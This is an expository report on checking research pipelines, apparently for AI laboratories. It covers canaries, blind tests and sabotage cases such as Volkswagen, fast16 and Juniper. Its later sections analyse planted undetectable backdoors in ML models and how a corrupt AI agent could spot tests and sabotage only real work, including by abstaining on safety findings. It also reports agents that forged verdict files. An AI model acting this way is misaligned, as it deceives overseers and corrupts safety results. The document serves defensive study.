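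Blocking a batch when its closing canary fails works very well against faults that affect every run, because the laboratory publishes none of the 50 corrupted results. It does little against rare faults. A fault that affects 10% of runs also corrupts 50 results on average before a canary fails, but the laboratory has already released 45 of them in earlier batches whose canaries passed, so it can hold back only five. For a fault that affects 1% of runs, blocking holds back an average of 0.5 corrupted results, and the laboratory has to trace and withdraw the rest.

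Running checks after publication causes no delay, but other agents may build on a wrong result within hours. A sensible policy is to let agents use unchecked results in exploratory work if they are labeled as unchecked, and to require a passing canary before anyone puts a result in a paper, adopts it as a baseline or uses it to train the next model.

### Holding results and repeating the check

When a canary fails, the pipeline should immediately hold all results produced since the last pass and pause any job that depends on them. For patients' tests, Gruber and colleagues recommend confirming the failure first and stopping only if it recurs. A research pipeline can stop sooner because most research can wait a few hours, while a hospital may have a patient waiting for an answer.

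The laboratory then repeats the check. One more run is often useless. Suppose there is a 1% chance at each check that a fault has lowered the canary's true mean by 1.6 points. A failed single run raises that probability to 37%. If the repeat passes, the probability falls only to 33%, because a faulty pipeline would also pass 84% of the time. If the mean of four new runs passes instead, the probability falls to 9%. Gruber and colleagues likewise warn against simply retesting the same control sample, since the second result will probably be within the limits whatever caused the first failure.

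Some laboratories repeat a failed test until it passes and ignore the failures. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found drug manufacturers doing this, and the FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls it "testing into compliance". Under the guidance, each firm should set the maximum number of retests in advance, keep all the original data and often have a second analyst do the retest. If the firm finds no error in the first test, it has no scientific basis for replacing that result with a later pass.

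Retrying does so much harm because it gives a fault more chances to go undetected. If the laboratory accepts any pass in three attempts, a check that catches a fault 84% of the time catches it only 60% of the time, and one that catches it 16% of the time catches it only 0.4% of the time. An automated scheduler may do this without anybody deciding to, because schedulers often restart failed jobs. If it restarts the canary on another machine, the canary may pass while the faulty machine goes back to real work. The scheduler should therefore treat a failed canary differently from a crashed job, and first save the machine's name, the inputs and the intermediate files.

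Averaging the failure with the retests can hide it too. The FDA gives the example of a drug that must contain between 90% and 110% of the stated dose. A first test gives 89%, and two retests give 90% and 91%. The three results average 90%, which would pass, although the retests tend to confirm that the dose is low. In another example, the first test gives 89.5% and seven retests all fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. The manufacturer may conclude that the first result was wrong, but only after a full investigation of both the laboratory and the production process.

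Resetting the baseline to match the latest runs also destroys evidence, because the canary passes again while the fault remains and its record no longer shows when the fault began. Sometimes a known change makes a new baseline necessary. For example, Gruber and colleagues explain that a new batch of control material can shift the mean, so laboratories estimate it again, usually from ten measurements on different days. An AI laboratory that replaces a canary's dataset should run the old and new versions side by side for a while.

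### Testing the check itself

If a check keeps failing, the check itself may be faulty. The stored answer may be wrong, or the planted effect may contain an error, as LIGO's did. Medical laboratories open a fresh vial of control material in case the old one has evaporated or been badly stored. The equivalent here is to rebuild the canary's inputs from the original source, then run the check on an archived pipeline known to be sound, which should pass, and on a copy with a planted fault, which should fail.

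This second test matters most for checks that have been passing. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) argues that a faulty verifier is worse than none because it creates false confidence, and gives an example. The researchers had written code to repair wrong results from graphics processors, and a harness to measure how long the repairs took. The harness rearranged a matrix in memory, which the repair code then read in the wrong order. The code failed without a warning, so every recorded repair time was only the time it took to fail. One clue was that the step that locates the errors seemed to take only 0.2% of the repair time. The harness now starts timing only after a trial repair has succeeded.

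### Finding the faulty component

If the check is sound, the laboratory can locate the fault by swapping one component at a time for a trusted version. Suppose the canary's mean has fallen from 71.2 to 69.6. An engineer restores only last month's data loader, and the mean returns to 71.2. The engineer then puts the new loader into last month's pipeline, and the mean drops to 69.6. These two results are strong evidence that the loader is at fault. If the second swap had made no difference, the cause would more likely be a conflict between the new loader and another new component.

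When many components have changed, it is faster to swap half of them at once and continue with whichever half contains the fault. With 16 changes, this takes four steps instead of as many as 15. Each step needs several runs because the scores vary. The mean of four runs has a standard deviation of 0.4, so if the engineer treats a mean below 70.4 as faulty, each step will be wrong about 2% of the time and the whole search about 9% of the time. Repeating the final swap in both directions will expose most of these mistakes.

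If a fault affects only 10% of inputs, the canary will pass 90% of the time after any swap, and the engineer can easily mistake the swapped component for the cause. The engineer should therefore first find an input that triggers the fault every time and use it throughout the search. Dixit and colleagues could trace the lost files to core 59 because they had particular numbers for which it always computed the wrong result. A version that passed last month's canary may already have had the fault, so a component that someone else wrote is a safer choice for the trusted version.

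### Finding and rerunning the affected results

The results on hold since the last pass may be only a small part of the damage. To find the rest, the laboratory needs a provenance record for every result, listing the version of each component, the machine, the settings, a fingerprint of the data and any earlier results used to produce it. The laboratory searches these records for the faulty version to find the results that used it directly, then traces the later results that relied on those, repeating this until it finds no more.

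These records are only useful if they are complete. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents XCIENTIST, a system in which AI agents propose, test and write up ideas in machine learning. Before XCIENTIST accepts any experiment, a program scans the code for references to files outside the project's folder. If it finds one, the agents have to repair the code, because otherwise nobody could reconstruct exactly what ran. When agents copy code from another project, they also have to record its source.

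When a control fails, medical laboratories often work backwards, retesting patients' samples in batches of ten until a whole batch needs no correction, as Gruber and colleagues describe. This works if the fault affected nearly every sample. If it affected only 10% of them, a batch of ten has a 35% chance of containing no affected samples, and the search may stop far too early. Searching by component version avoids this.

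Before rerunning anything, the laboratory should repair the component and check that the canary passes. It can then work forward from the earliest results, since a later result needs no rerun if the results it relied on have not changed. Knowing what triggers the fault saves more work. For the harness that loses long answers, an engineer can regrade the stored answers without retraining any model, and can skip every experiment in which the harness marked all 1,000 answers. After regrading, the failure rate for Method A would rise from 9.1% to 20.0%.

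Some consequences are harder to undo. If the laboratory has already trained its next model with Method A, regrading won't change that model. The laboratory has to withdraw the claim that Method A works and tell everyone who used the method, including the agents that adopted it as a baseline. If it can't rerun an experiment, it should mark the result as invalid and leave it in the record, as medical laboratories do when they no longer have a patient's sample.

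### Who runs the checks

An agent tasked with making an experiment succeed has an incentive to get past the checks, and it may do so if it can alter the verdict. In *SaltBench* (2026), two of the AI agents tested forged a verdict file in their own working folder, but their scores did not change because the scoring program never read that file. A pipeline that decides what to publish should likewise read the verdict from storage that the working agents cannot write to.

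Drug manufacturers separate these roles by having a quality unit, not the analyst, decide whether to release a batch. Gruber and colleagues prefer control materials from a company independent of the instrument's maker, because the maker's own controls may share its errors. For the same reason, the team that wrote a grader shouldn't be the only one to write its canaries.

XCIENTIST divides the work between AI agents called workers and validators. Before each stage, a written contract sets out what the worker must do, which files it may change and what evidence it must produce. The validator compares the evidence with the contract and can send the work back. It has instructions to judge raw output and changed files, and to ignore the worker's summary of them.

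The instructions also tell validators to reject fake smoke tests. A smoke test is a short run that shows whether a program works at all. A worker could fake one by replacing the real model with a stub that always returns a plausible answer, or by showing only that the program loads. XCIENTIST therefore forbids workers from using synthetic data or stand-ins for the model, and the last smoke test must run the whole experiment on real data. Passing it lets the study proceed, but the final results must come from full runs. If the system runs out of attempts, it records this as the reason it stopped and doesn't present the study as complete.

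A ban on all synthetic data would also rule out many planted effects and known-answer tests. A pipeline can keep these checks by letting validators prepare synthetic data and barring workers from doing so.

Wang and colleagues audited the claims of XCIENTIST and three other systems on three research tasks. With a fixed budget for gathering evidence, the auditors could not verify 7.2% of XCIENTIST's records, compared with 41.8% to 58.6% for the other systems. This is evidence that XCIENTIST keeps better records, but the study did not test how much of the difference came from the validators or show that they catch most errors. In one traffic-forecasting study, the agents set out to add a correction to an existing model but replaced the model instead, and later versions had to fix this.

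The validators can also share blind spots with the workers, particularly if both use the same language model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on the validators' judgement. Their automated audit had a similar weakness. Human reviewers checked 20 of its labels and changed six, five of them because the reviewers recovered records the audit had lacked.

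## Flaws that activate only outside the tests

The earlier detection formula assumes that tests trigger a fault as often as real runs do. Let f be the share of real runs that trigger the fault and g the share of tests that do. If every test that triggers the fault fails, the chance that at least one of k tests catches it is 1 − (1 − g)^k, which does not depend on f. An adversary can choose a trigger that occurs in 10%, or even 90%, of real runs but in no tests, and then no number of passes is evidence about f.

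This can also happen by accident, when software runs differently under test. OpenSSL, which maintains a widely used encryption library, reported a bug of this kind in one of its random number generators. In normal use, the generator had to discard its first block of output and check that each later block differed from the one before. The expected output in the official tests included the first block, so the developers added a test mode that kept it. A bug in the code that discarded the block made the generator repeat itself under the library's usual settings. The module passed the official tests several hundred times because the test mode never ran the faulty code. In normal use, the check on successive blocks stopped the generator immediately, but nobody had been using it, so the failure went unnoticed.

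### What the adversary knows and controls

How well each check holds up depends on what the adversary knows about the tests and which parts of the pipeline they control.

| Adversary | Known-answer tests and canaries | Reference results | Planted effects | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the tests | Work, if they resemble real work | Work, if they resemble real work | Work | Work, if the flaw breaks a relation |
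| Knows the list of tests | Fail, except on inputs added later | Fail | Work, if their place and size are secret | Work only for relations the flaw can't preserve |
| Recognises tests at run time | Fail, even on new inputs | Fail | Work, if they look like real data | Work only for relations the flaw can't preserve |
| Controls the reporting | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail, unless a separate program checks the raw records |
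| Writes the tests | Fail | Work, if someone else holds the reference | Work, if someone else plants them | Work, if someone else writes them |

An adversary who doesn't know the tests is in much the same position as a careless programmer, so the earlier formulas apply. An adversary who knows the tests can exempt every test input from the flaw, and any AI agent that can read the folder containing the canaries knows them. If the laboratory later adds a canary drawn at random from real work, it still triggers the flaw with probability f.

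An adversary doesn't need the list of tests if the flawed component can recognise a test from its input at run time. New canaries then help only if they look like real work. Planted effects are harder to evade because they sit inside a real run. If a harness detects a planted answer and therefore grades the whole batch honestly, it also grades the real answers honestly. To grade only the real answers dishonestly, it has to recognise each planted answer individually.

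Invariant checks run on the real work, so the laboratory doesn't have to disguise anything. But someone who knows which relations the laboratory checks can choose a flaw that preserves them, as with the grader that marks long harmful answers as refusals.

An adversary who controls how test results are reported needs no trigger, because they can report a false result whatever the test found. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme, sent the operators false readings that made the centrifuges look healthy, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The malware went undetected for three years, until it spread to machines outside the plant and made them crash.

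A known-answer test can miss tampering if the intruder also changes the stored answers. Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, sold firewalls that used a random number generator with a built-in constant. Anyone who chose that constant in a particular way could predict the generator's output and decrypt the traffic. In 2012 an intruder replaced the constant. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues report in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that the altered and repaired versions differ in the constant and in the stored test answers that go with it. This suggests that the intruder changed both and that the test therefore continued to pass.

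Statistical tests of the output couldn't have detected the change, since the output looked equally random with either constant. Juniper announced the intrusion in December 2015, after an internal review of the code. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a later account of the case, points out that the change that broke the encryption only replaced a few constants, so a reviewer had little to notice. If someone had kept a copy of the original test answers where the intruder couldn't reach it, the next test against that copy would have failed.

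### Volkswagen's defeat device

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. In this test a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published sequence of speeds. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and time since the engine started. When these matched the test, the car ran its emission controls fully. The EPA said that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

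Engineers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit on the road, although both had passed on the rollers. Repeating the official test would never have exposed this. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the instruments were probably not at fault. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the deception only when regulators refused to approve its next models.

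The software was easy to expose once somebody took measurements on the road, because it cheated on every journey that didn't resemble the test. A saboteur can also do the reverse and design a system that works correctly by default and goes wrong only when it detects its target. Most tests will miss that flaw even if the system can't detect that it is being tested.

### fast16

fast16 is malware of this second kind, and it attacked scientific calculations. Its core components date from 2005, but the first public analysis, SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), appeared only in April 2026. The malware altered simulation programs as the computer loaded them, so that some of their results came out wrong. It also copied itself to other machines on the same network. An engineer who repeated a calculation on a neighbouring computer would therefore probably have got the same wrong answer.

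SentinelOne compared the malware's 101 search rules with a large collection of software from the period to find out which programs it attacked. Fewer than ten files matched two or more of the rules, and they were precision tools for fields such as civil engineering and physics. In May the security company Symantec confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. Symantec's *Fast16* concludes that the malware interfered only with full-scale simulations of explosions, and only under conditions that point to nuclear weapons research. Someone simulating a car crash on an infected computer would have got correct results.

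David Albright, a physicist interviewed by Zetter Zero Day, believes the target was Iran's weapons programme. The false results would have made designs look like failures, and he thinks the aim was to waste the engineers' time.

The usual known-answer test would have passed, because engineers typically verify a simulation program on a small problem with a textbook solution, which wouldn't have triggered the malware. A routine canary would have passed too, because it is normally much smaller than a full-scale run. A negative control comparing two identical runs would have shown no difference, because the malware changed both in the same way.

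The engineers could have exposed the malware by reproducing a reference result, if they had archived a full-scale run of the right kind before the infection. Even then, they might have blamed the difference on a software update. The malware contained rules for up to ten versions of the two programs, and the attackers seem to have added the rules for one older version after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers may have gone back to the older version when their results looked wrong, and that the attackers then targeted that version as well. The evidence is thin, but if Symantec is right, the engineers swapped a suspect component for a trusted one, as the previous section recommends, and the attackers then corrupted the replacement.

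A planted effect could have exposed the malware only in a full-scale run. The engineers could have changed an input by an amount whose effect they could calculate separately, then compared the calculated change with the simulated one. Because the malware reduced some outputs, the pipeline would probably have recovered only part of the planted change. But people run large simulations because they can't calculate most effects any other way.

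Invariant checks might have worked best. Symantec notes that the malware altered single output values, which could make them inconsistent with other values that depend on them. For example, if a 1,000-kilogram car slows at 200 metres per second squared in a crash, the force on it must be 200,000 newtons. If malware reduces the reported force to 180,000 newtons but doesn't change the mass or acceleration, a program that checks whether force equals mass times acceleration will find the 10% gap. The check would miss the change if the infected program calculated the acceleration from the false force, because the two values would then agree. Nobody has reported running such a check on the infected programs.

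SentinelOne writes that checking the calculations on a separate system would have foiled the sabotage. That system would have needed to be outside the infected network, because a second computer in the same building was probably infected too.

It is unclear whether the victims noticed anything wrong. Symantec thinks an expert might have seen inconsistencies in graphs that looked reasonable to a layman. Albright told Zetter Zero Day that cuts of 1 to 5% would probably not have looked unusual. He expects the engineers saw bad results and tried to fix sound designs. A failed check is of little use if everyone blames the experiment instead of the pipeline.

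### Backdoors that no query can find

fast16's trigger was narrow, but a tester who happened to run the right kind of simulation would have met it. In a machine-learning model, an adversary can make the trigger practically impossible to find by trying inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove this for a client who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. In their example, a bank buys a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few digits in any application so that the model approves it. This hidden mechanism is a backdoor.

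The proof uses digital signatures. A signer has a secret key for making signatures and publishes a second key that anyone can use to verify them. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature in a realistic amount of time. The company takes an honest model and adds a step that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a signature, then verifies the signature. If the signature is valid, the modified model gives whatever answer the company wants, and otherwise it gives the honest model's answer.

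A tester would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the two models differ. Suppose only one in 2¹²⁸ possible strings is a valid signature for a given message. A tester who tried a billion random strings every second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten trillion of finding one. In the detection formula, g is above zero but too small for any feasible number of tests to help. Choosing inputs more cleverly doesn't help either, because finding the difference that way would amount to breaking the signature scheme.

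The theorem assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. The result holds for every training procedure and every tester with realistic computing power. Seeing some backdoored applications doesn't allow anyone to make new ones. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because the company can build the network so that ordinary training steps leave its weights unchanged.

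The theorem applies to testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers. Someone who reads the model's code or weights may find the verification step, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. They also give a second construction that nobody can detect efficiently, even with all the weights and the training data. There, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof covers particular networks with a single hidden layer and assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice, are hard.

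This second backdoor is easier to copy because the company activates it by adding the same secret pattern to every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both hidden from inspection and impossible to copy, and whether the hidden kind could survive further training.

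*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to some networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. Honest and backdoored models then come from almost the same distribution, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power can barely tell them apart. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, if the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the best possible inspector would guess correctly about 55% of the time.

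The backdoor in these deep networks instead lets its owner change an input a great deal while barely changing the output, which could make a dangerous input look harmless. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, where someone without the key can find changes that work better than the company's.

Other work is moving towards the networks that laboratories use in practice. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies its method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and to transformers, which underlie most language models. It also mentions an earlier backdoor for language models that no efficient search can trigger, even with access to the weights, though inspection might still reveal it.

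### What the theorem means for a pipeline

A backdoor of this kind can stay undetected only if ordinary data almost never activate it. This suits a company that wants to sell loan approvals, because its customers submit the altered applications. A saboteur who wants to falsify research, however, needs the trigger to occur in real experiments. A backdoored grader that marks every signed answer as a refusal has no effect until a model produces signed answers. The saboteur must also corrupt that model, or the code that passes its answers to the grader, which gives inspectors a second place to look. If the laboratory stores the answers, it has copies of the trigger and can regrade the answers with a different grader.

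The theorem also leaves open whether a laboratory can remove a backdoor that it can't detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is sometimes possible. They start with a program that adds numbers and wraps round at a limit. Suppose the limit is 100, so the program keeps only the last two digits, and a saboteur has made it give a wrong answer for 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60, which is 77, and for 25 − 60, which wraps round to 65. The user then asks for 77 + 65, which is 142 and wraps round to the correct answer, 42. The program never receives 17 and 25 together, so the backdoor doesn't activate.

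Some of the random questions may meet other triggers. If the program gets a random 15% of all questions wrong, a calculation that uses three questions will fail about 39% of the time. The user can repeat the calculation 101 times with different random numbers and take the majority answer, which will be wrong only about 1% of the time.

The paper extends this idea to models whose correct answers follow, at least approximately, a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple rules. A laboratory could probably use it to protect matrix multiplication in a numerical library, because multiplication is linear. The method wouldn't work for a grader that decides whether an answer is harmful, because nobody knows how to split that judgement into random pieces and recombine the results.

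### A known outcome as a sign of a test

Tests of a research pipeline are easier to recognize than tests of a car's emissions. A regulator can measure a car's exhaust on any journey, without knowing in advance what the result should be. A canary experiment must have a known outcome, which an experiment at the frontier of research can't have. An adversary who can judge whether a question already has an answer can therefore separate many canaries from real work without seeing the list of tests. A flaw that activates only on new questions would affect nearly all original research but no canary taken from a published paper.

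An AI agent is well placed to judge whether a question is a test because it has read much of the literature. Zhang and Li's agents could answer most questions about gene activity without the data, and an agent that can answer a question from memory can also suspect that whoever asked already knows the answer.

Real projects also include experiments with known outcomes, because researchers rerun baselines, repeat earlier measurements and check their equipment. A familiar question therefore isn't proof of a test, but a saboteur loses little by leaving all such experiments alone. In the safety-training example, the baseline's 20% failure rate can be correct while the harness falsely reports 9.1% for Method A. A correct baseline even makes the false comparison more convincing.

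Only the tester needs to know the outcome of a known-answer test, so a laboratory can plant an effect in unpublished data or invent a new task, which leaves the agent no answer to remember. This works against an agent that looks for familiar questions, but an invented task may look artificial in other ways, so the laboratory also has to disguise it as ordinary work. Invariant checks avoid this problem because they apply to experiments whose outcome nobody knows.

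The argument also depends on how much information the corrupt component has. An agent that plans an experiment and writes the paper has access to the research question. A numerical library receives only arrays of numbers, so it has to infer whether the work is new from indirect clues such as the arrays' size. It will sometimes mistake a canary for new work and corrupt it. Novelty is therefore a much more useful trigger for a corrupt agent than for a corrupt library.

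### What a trigger costs the saboteur

Tests limit the harm a flaw can do even if they never catch it, because the saboteur has to leave alone anything that might be a test. Suppose a corrupt agent tries to tell canaries from real runs and sometimes makes mistakes. The laboratory completes 500 real runs a day, with one canary after every 50, and any canary the agent sabotages fails visibly.

| Agent's strategy | Real runs sabotaged | Canaries sabotaged by mistake | Corrupted results a day | Average time until a canary fails |
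|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90% | 1% | 450 | 10 days |
| Cautious | 10% | 0.01% | 50 | 1,000 days |

The tests force the agent to choose between being caught quickly and corrupting fewer results each day. A cautious agent would corrupt a ninth as many results per day as a bold one, but it would corrupt an average of 50,000 before its first mistake, compared with 4,500 for the bold one. It can also do great harm with very few results if it picks important ones, such as those used to decide whether a model is safe to release. Limiting the number of corrupted results therefore helps most when no single result matters much.

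The second drawback for the saboteur is that an inspector may find the trigger. In the original harness, the time limit that discards long answers could be an honest mistake. If the saboteur adds a line that applies the limit only to datasets missing from the list of canaries, the tests will miss the flaw, but the line has no innocent purpose, so a reviewer who finds it will know that somebody meant to deceive. Tests that the saboteur knows about can therefore make sabotage easier to prove even when they don't detect it.

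fast16 supports this argument up to a point. Its rules were so specific that analysts could work out two decades later which programs and what kind of simulation it attacked. But somebody had to look first. A sample had been on VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs, since October 2017. Only one of those programs flagged it as malicious, and with limited confidence, according to SentinelOne. One of the company's researchers found the sample in 2019 and tried for years to decipher it, as Zetter Zero Day reports, before he and a colleague succeeded with the help of AI. A laboratory whose agents write thousands of lines of code a day needs to find a trigger much faster than that.

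Inspection is less likely to succeed when the corrupt component is a model. A person can read a trigger condition in ordinary code, but a neural network's trigger is spread over its weights, and the theorems on hidden backdoors show that in some networks no efficient inspection can find it. An AI agent may not need a fixed trigger, because it can judge each case separately. The evidence would then be in its transcripts and the code it wrote, where auditors have trouble spotting sabotage. This is a good reason to leave counting, averaging and comparing to short programs that people can read, and to use models only for the steps that need judgement.

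## Making tests hard to tell from real work

Unlike a blind test, which looks like ordinary work, a declared test is labelled as a test. A saboteur can therefore exempt declared tests from a flaw without having to work out which tasks are tests. Declared tests also mislead when nobody intends harm, because people are more careful when they know someone will check the result.

### How laboratories treat declared tests

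Medical laboratories regularly analyse samples of known content from an outside organisation, a practice called proficiency testing. Most programmes tell laboratories which samples are tests and announce the delivery dates in advance. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes how this distorts the results. A laboratory may measure the test sample several times and report the average, but measure an ordinary sample only once. Averaging four measurements halves the random error, so the laboratory looks twice as precise as it is on ordinary samples. Anecdotally, some laboratories also stop other work and recalibrate their instruments for the test.

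Parsons, Reilly and colleagues measured this effect in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (2001). They sent up to 42 certified laboratories the same blood both as a declared test and disguised as a patient's sample. A result was acceptable if it came within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target, whichever was larger. The laboratories returned unacceptable results for 4.5% of the declared samples and 17.7% of the blind ones. The declared tests alone would therefore have underestimated the error rate by a factor of about four.

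In the first phase of the study, 13 of 22 laboratories did significantly worse on blind samples than on declared ones. Seven met the required standard of 80% acceptable results on declared samples but not on blind ones. Parsons and colleagues conclude that about 60% of laboratories make a special effort with declared samples, though the difference is usually too small to matter to a patient. Effort may not explain the whole difference, because a disguised sample also goes through the laboratory's ordinary reception and reporting, where errors unrelated to the measurement can occur.

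The US Center for Disease Control had made a similar comparison in the 1970s. In *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples* (LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues, 1977), hospitals and methadone clinics forwarded urine containing drugs to their laboratories as if it came from patients. The same laboratories received identical samples by post as declared tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the results, reporting that both missed drugs and false detections were more common in the blind samples. *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) reports that the agency went on to use blind surveys alongside posted tests and site visits.

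Software can favour declared tests too. If a scheduler sends every job named "canary" to an idle machine, the canary will miss faults that appear only under load. An agent that finds a folder called "tests" may rerun its analysis until the answer looks right, but analyse the next real dataset only once.

### Houston's blind tests

The Houston Forensic Science Center analyses evidence, mostly for the city's police. In September 2015 it began adding blind tests to its casework. A quality division, separate from the laboratories, prepares them. To imitate a drink-driving case, its staff buy blood with a known alcohol content, remove the supplier's label and pack the tubes in the kit that the police use. They invent a name, date of birth and driving licence number, and take a case number from the police's records system. Several officers let the division submit requests in their names. The staff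 tell the officer about each test, because an analyst who rang with a question might otherwise learn that the officer had never heard of the case.

By 2018 the target was one test for every 20 cases. Hundl and colleagues report that the division submitted 973 tests through the end of that year. Analysts completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests. Forty of the 901 were second opinions on firearms evidence, in which the examiner knew about the exercise. Analysts recognised 51 of the other 861, or 5.9%.

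| Type of evidence | Blind tests completed | Recognised | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood and urine | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| DNA | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Phones, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |

These figures include only the tests that analysts reported. The centre gives a gift card to anyone who correctly identifies a test and charges a dollar for a wrong guess. Analysts also have to give their reasons, which the quality division uses to improve the disguise. The scheme works because analysts have no reason to hide their suspicions. An AI agent that wanted to sabotage real work would keep its suspicions to itself, so an AI laboratory needs another way to measure how often its agents recognise tests.

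If the 810 tests that nobody recognised had been a random sample of casework, their results would give 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 0.4%. But most were blood or drug samples. The audio and video section completed only four tests, and a section that got half its cases wrong would pass four in a row 6% of the time.

The programme also found mistakes outside the analysis. On one drugs submission, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box on the police form asking for fingerprints from the packaging, and testing the drugs then ruled out the fingerprint work. A declared test of drug identification would probably not have included the form. The unexpected results, however, came from badly prepared tests. In one, the quality division had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs.

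A series of passes can also hide a consistent error. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* (Moral, Hundl et al., 2019) describes 317 of Houston's blind cases. Samples with a target of 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the legal limit for drivers in Texas, gave results from 0.073 to 0.078, with a mean of 0.075. Every result was below the target, but the tests passed because the results were within the measurement uncertainty of about 9%. The blood may have been slightly weaker than its supplier calculated. The deviation is visible only because the centre recorded the measured values as well as whether each test passed.

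Peterson and Gaensslen (2001), in *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing*, estimated that a blind DNA test would cost 7 to 50 times as much as a declared one. In their first trial of ten tests, one laboratory recognised its test, and two tests were never finished. In 2018 Houston's blind blood samples cost about 16 times as much as the declared tests for the same section, but most other sections spent almost nothing on blind tests, partly because the police gave them drugs, phones and guns that were due for destruction. Staff time is an additional expense, and Hundl and colleagues think that a programme needs at least two full-time people. An AI laboratory can generate most of its tests with software, so its main expenses are compute and the work of establishing the answers.

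### Tests that end without an answer

Houston's firearms examiners compare bullets or cartridge cases under a microscope to decide whether they came from the same gun, and can report a match, an elimination, or an inconclusive result. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 blind cases from December 2015 to June 2021. The examiners never matched items from different guns or eliminated items from the same gun, so no result was unsatisfactory.

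However, they called 225 comparisons inconclusive even though the test's makers knew the answer. The study gives this as 40.3% of 558 comparisons, but 29 of those involved fragments and similar items that nobody could have compared. Of the 529 comparisons with a definite answer, they called 42.5% inconclusive.

| Items compared | Inconclusive when from the same gun | Inconclusive when from different guns |
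|---|---|---|
| Bullets | 109 of 192 (57%) | 59 of 72 (82%) |
| Cartridge cases | 10 of 194 (5%) | 47 of 71 (66%) |

An examiner who called every comparison inconclusive would have had the same perfect record. The overall figure also does not show that examiners missed 31% of true matches but 74% of true eliminations. This difference matters in court because an elimination could clear a suspect.

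Neuman and colleagues do not count an inconclusive result as an error. Some bullets were too damaged to compare, some came from Glock pistols, which mark bullets poorly, and the centre deliberately chose difficult cases. Forcing examiners to decide could also produce wrong matches. These are good reasons to allow inconclusive results, but the scoring still has to take them into account. Neuman and colleagues agree that somebody should examine each inconclusive result where the makers expected a definite one. They could not do this reliably because the managers had not always recorded which items they expected to be inconclusive.

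The harness that loses long answers has the same kind of perfect record, because it leaves 120 harmful answers unmarked rather than marking them as refusals. A saboteur can use abstentions in the same way, by reporting that the evidence is unclear whenever an experiment finds a safety problem.

The tester should therefore write down the expected number of abstentions and set a limit before the test. Suppose a sound pipeline abstains on 10% of items of a certain difficulty. Given 40 such items, it will abstain on ten or more about 0.5% of the time, whereas a pipeline that abstains on 40% will do so about 98% of the time. The tester should count abstentions on planted improvements and planted harms separately, since a total could hide that a pipeline abstains only on the harms.

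### Clues that reveal a test

Many of Houston's tests were recognizable because they were too tidy. Analysts noticed neat handwriting on forms that police officers usually scrawl, so the quality division's staff began writing with their nondominant hand. One examiner thought some fired bullets and cartridge cases looked too clean. Another found fingerprints on a crowbar in places where nobody would hold it.

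Other tests were too similar to one another. Several blood kits with consecutive case numbers arrived at the same time and ended up in the same batch. Two analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same drug, compared their measurements and saw that they were almost identical. Supervisors now give similar tests to people who sit apart. In an AI laboratory, agents that share a message board or a memory file can all compare results, so the tester should also space similar tests out in time.

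A test may also carry a trace of the person who made it. One fingerprint examiner recognised a test because the record of who had handled the item listed the quality division. Zhang and Li had a similar problem when they edited datasets to see whether AI agents would follow the evidence. The compression format gzip can store a file's original name inside the compressed file. During development, they found that an agent had read such a name and worked out that they had swapped some of the data. The files also contained summaries, calculated before the edit, that would have shown the original values.

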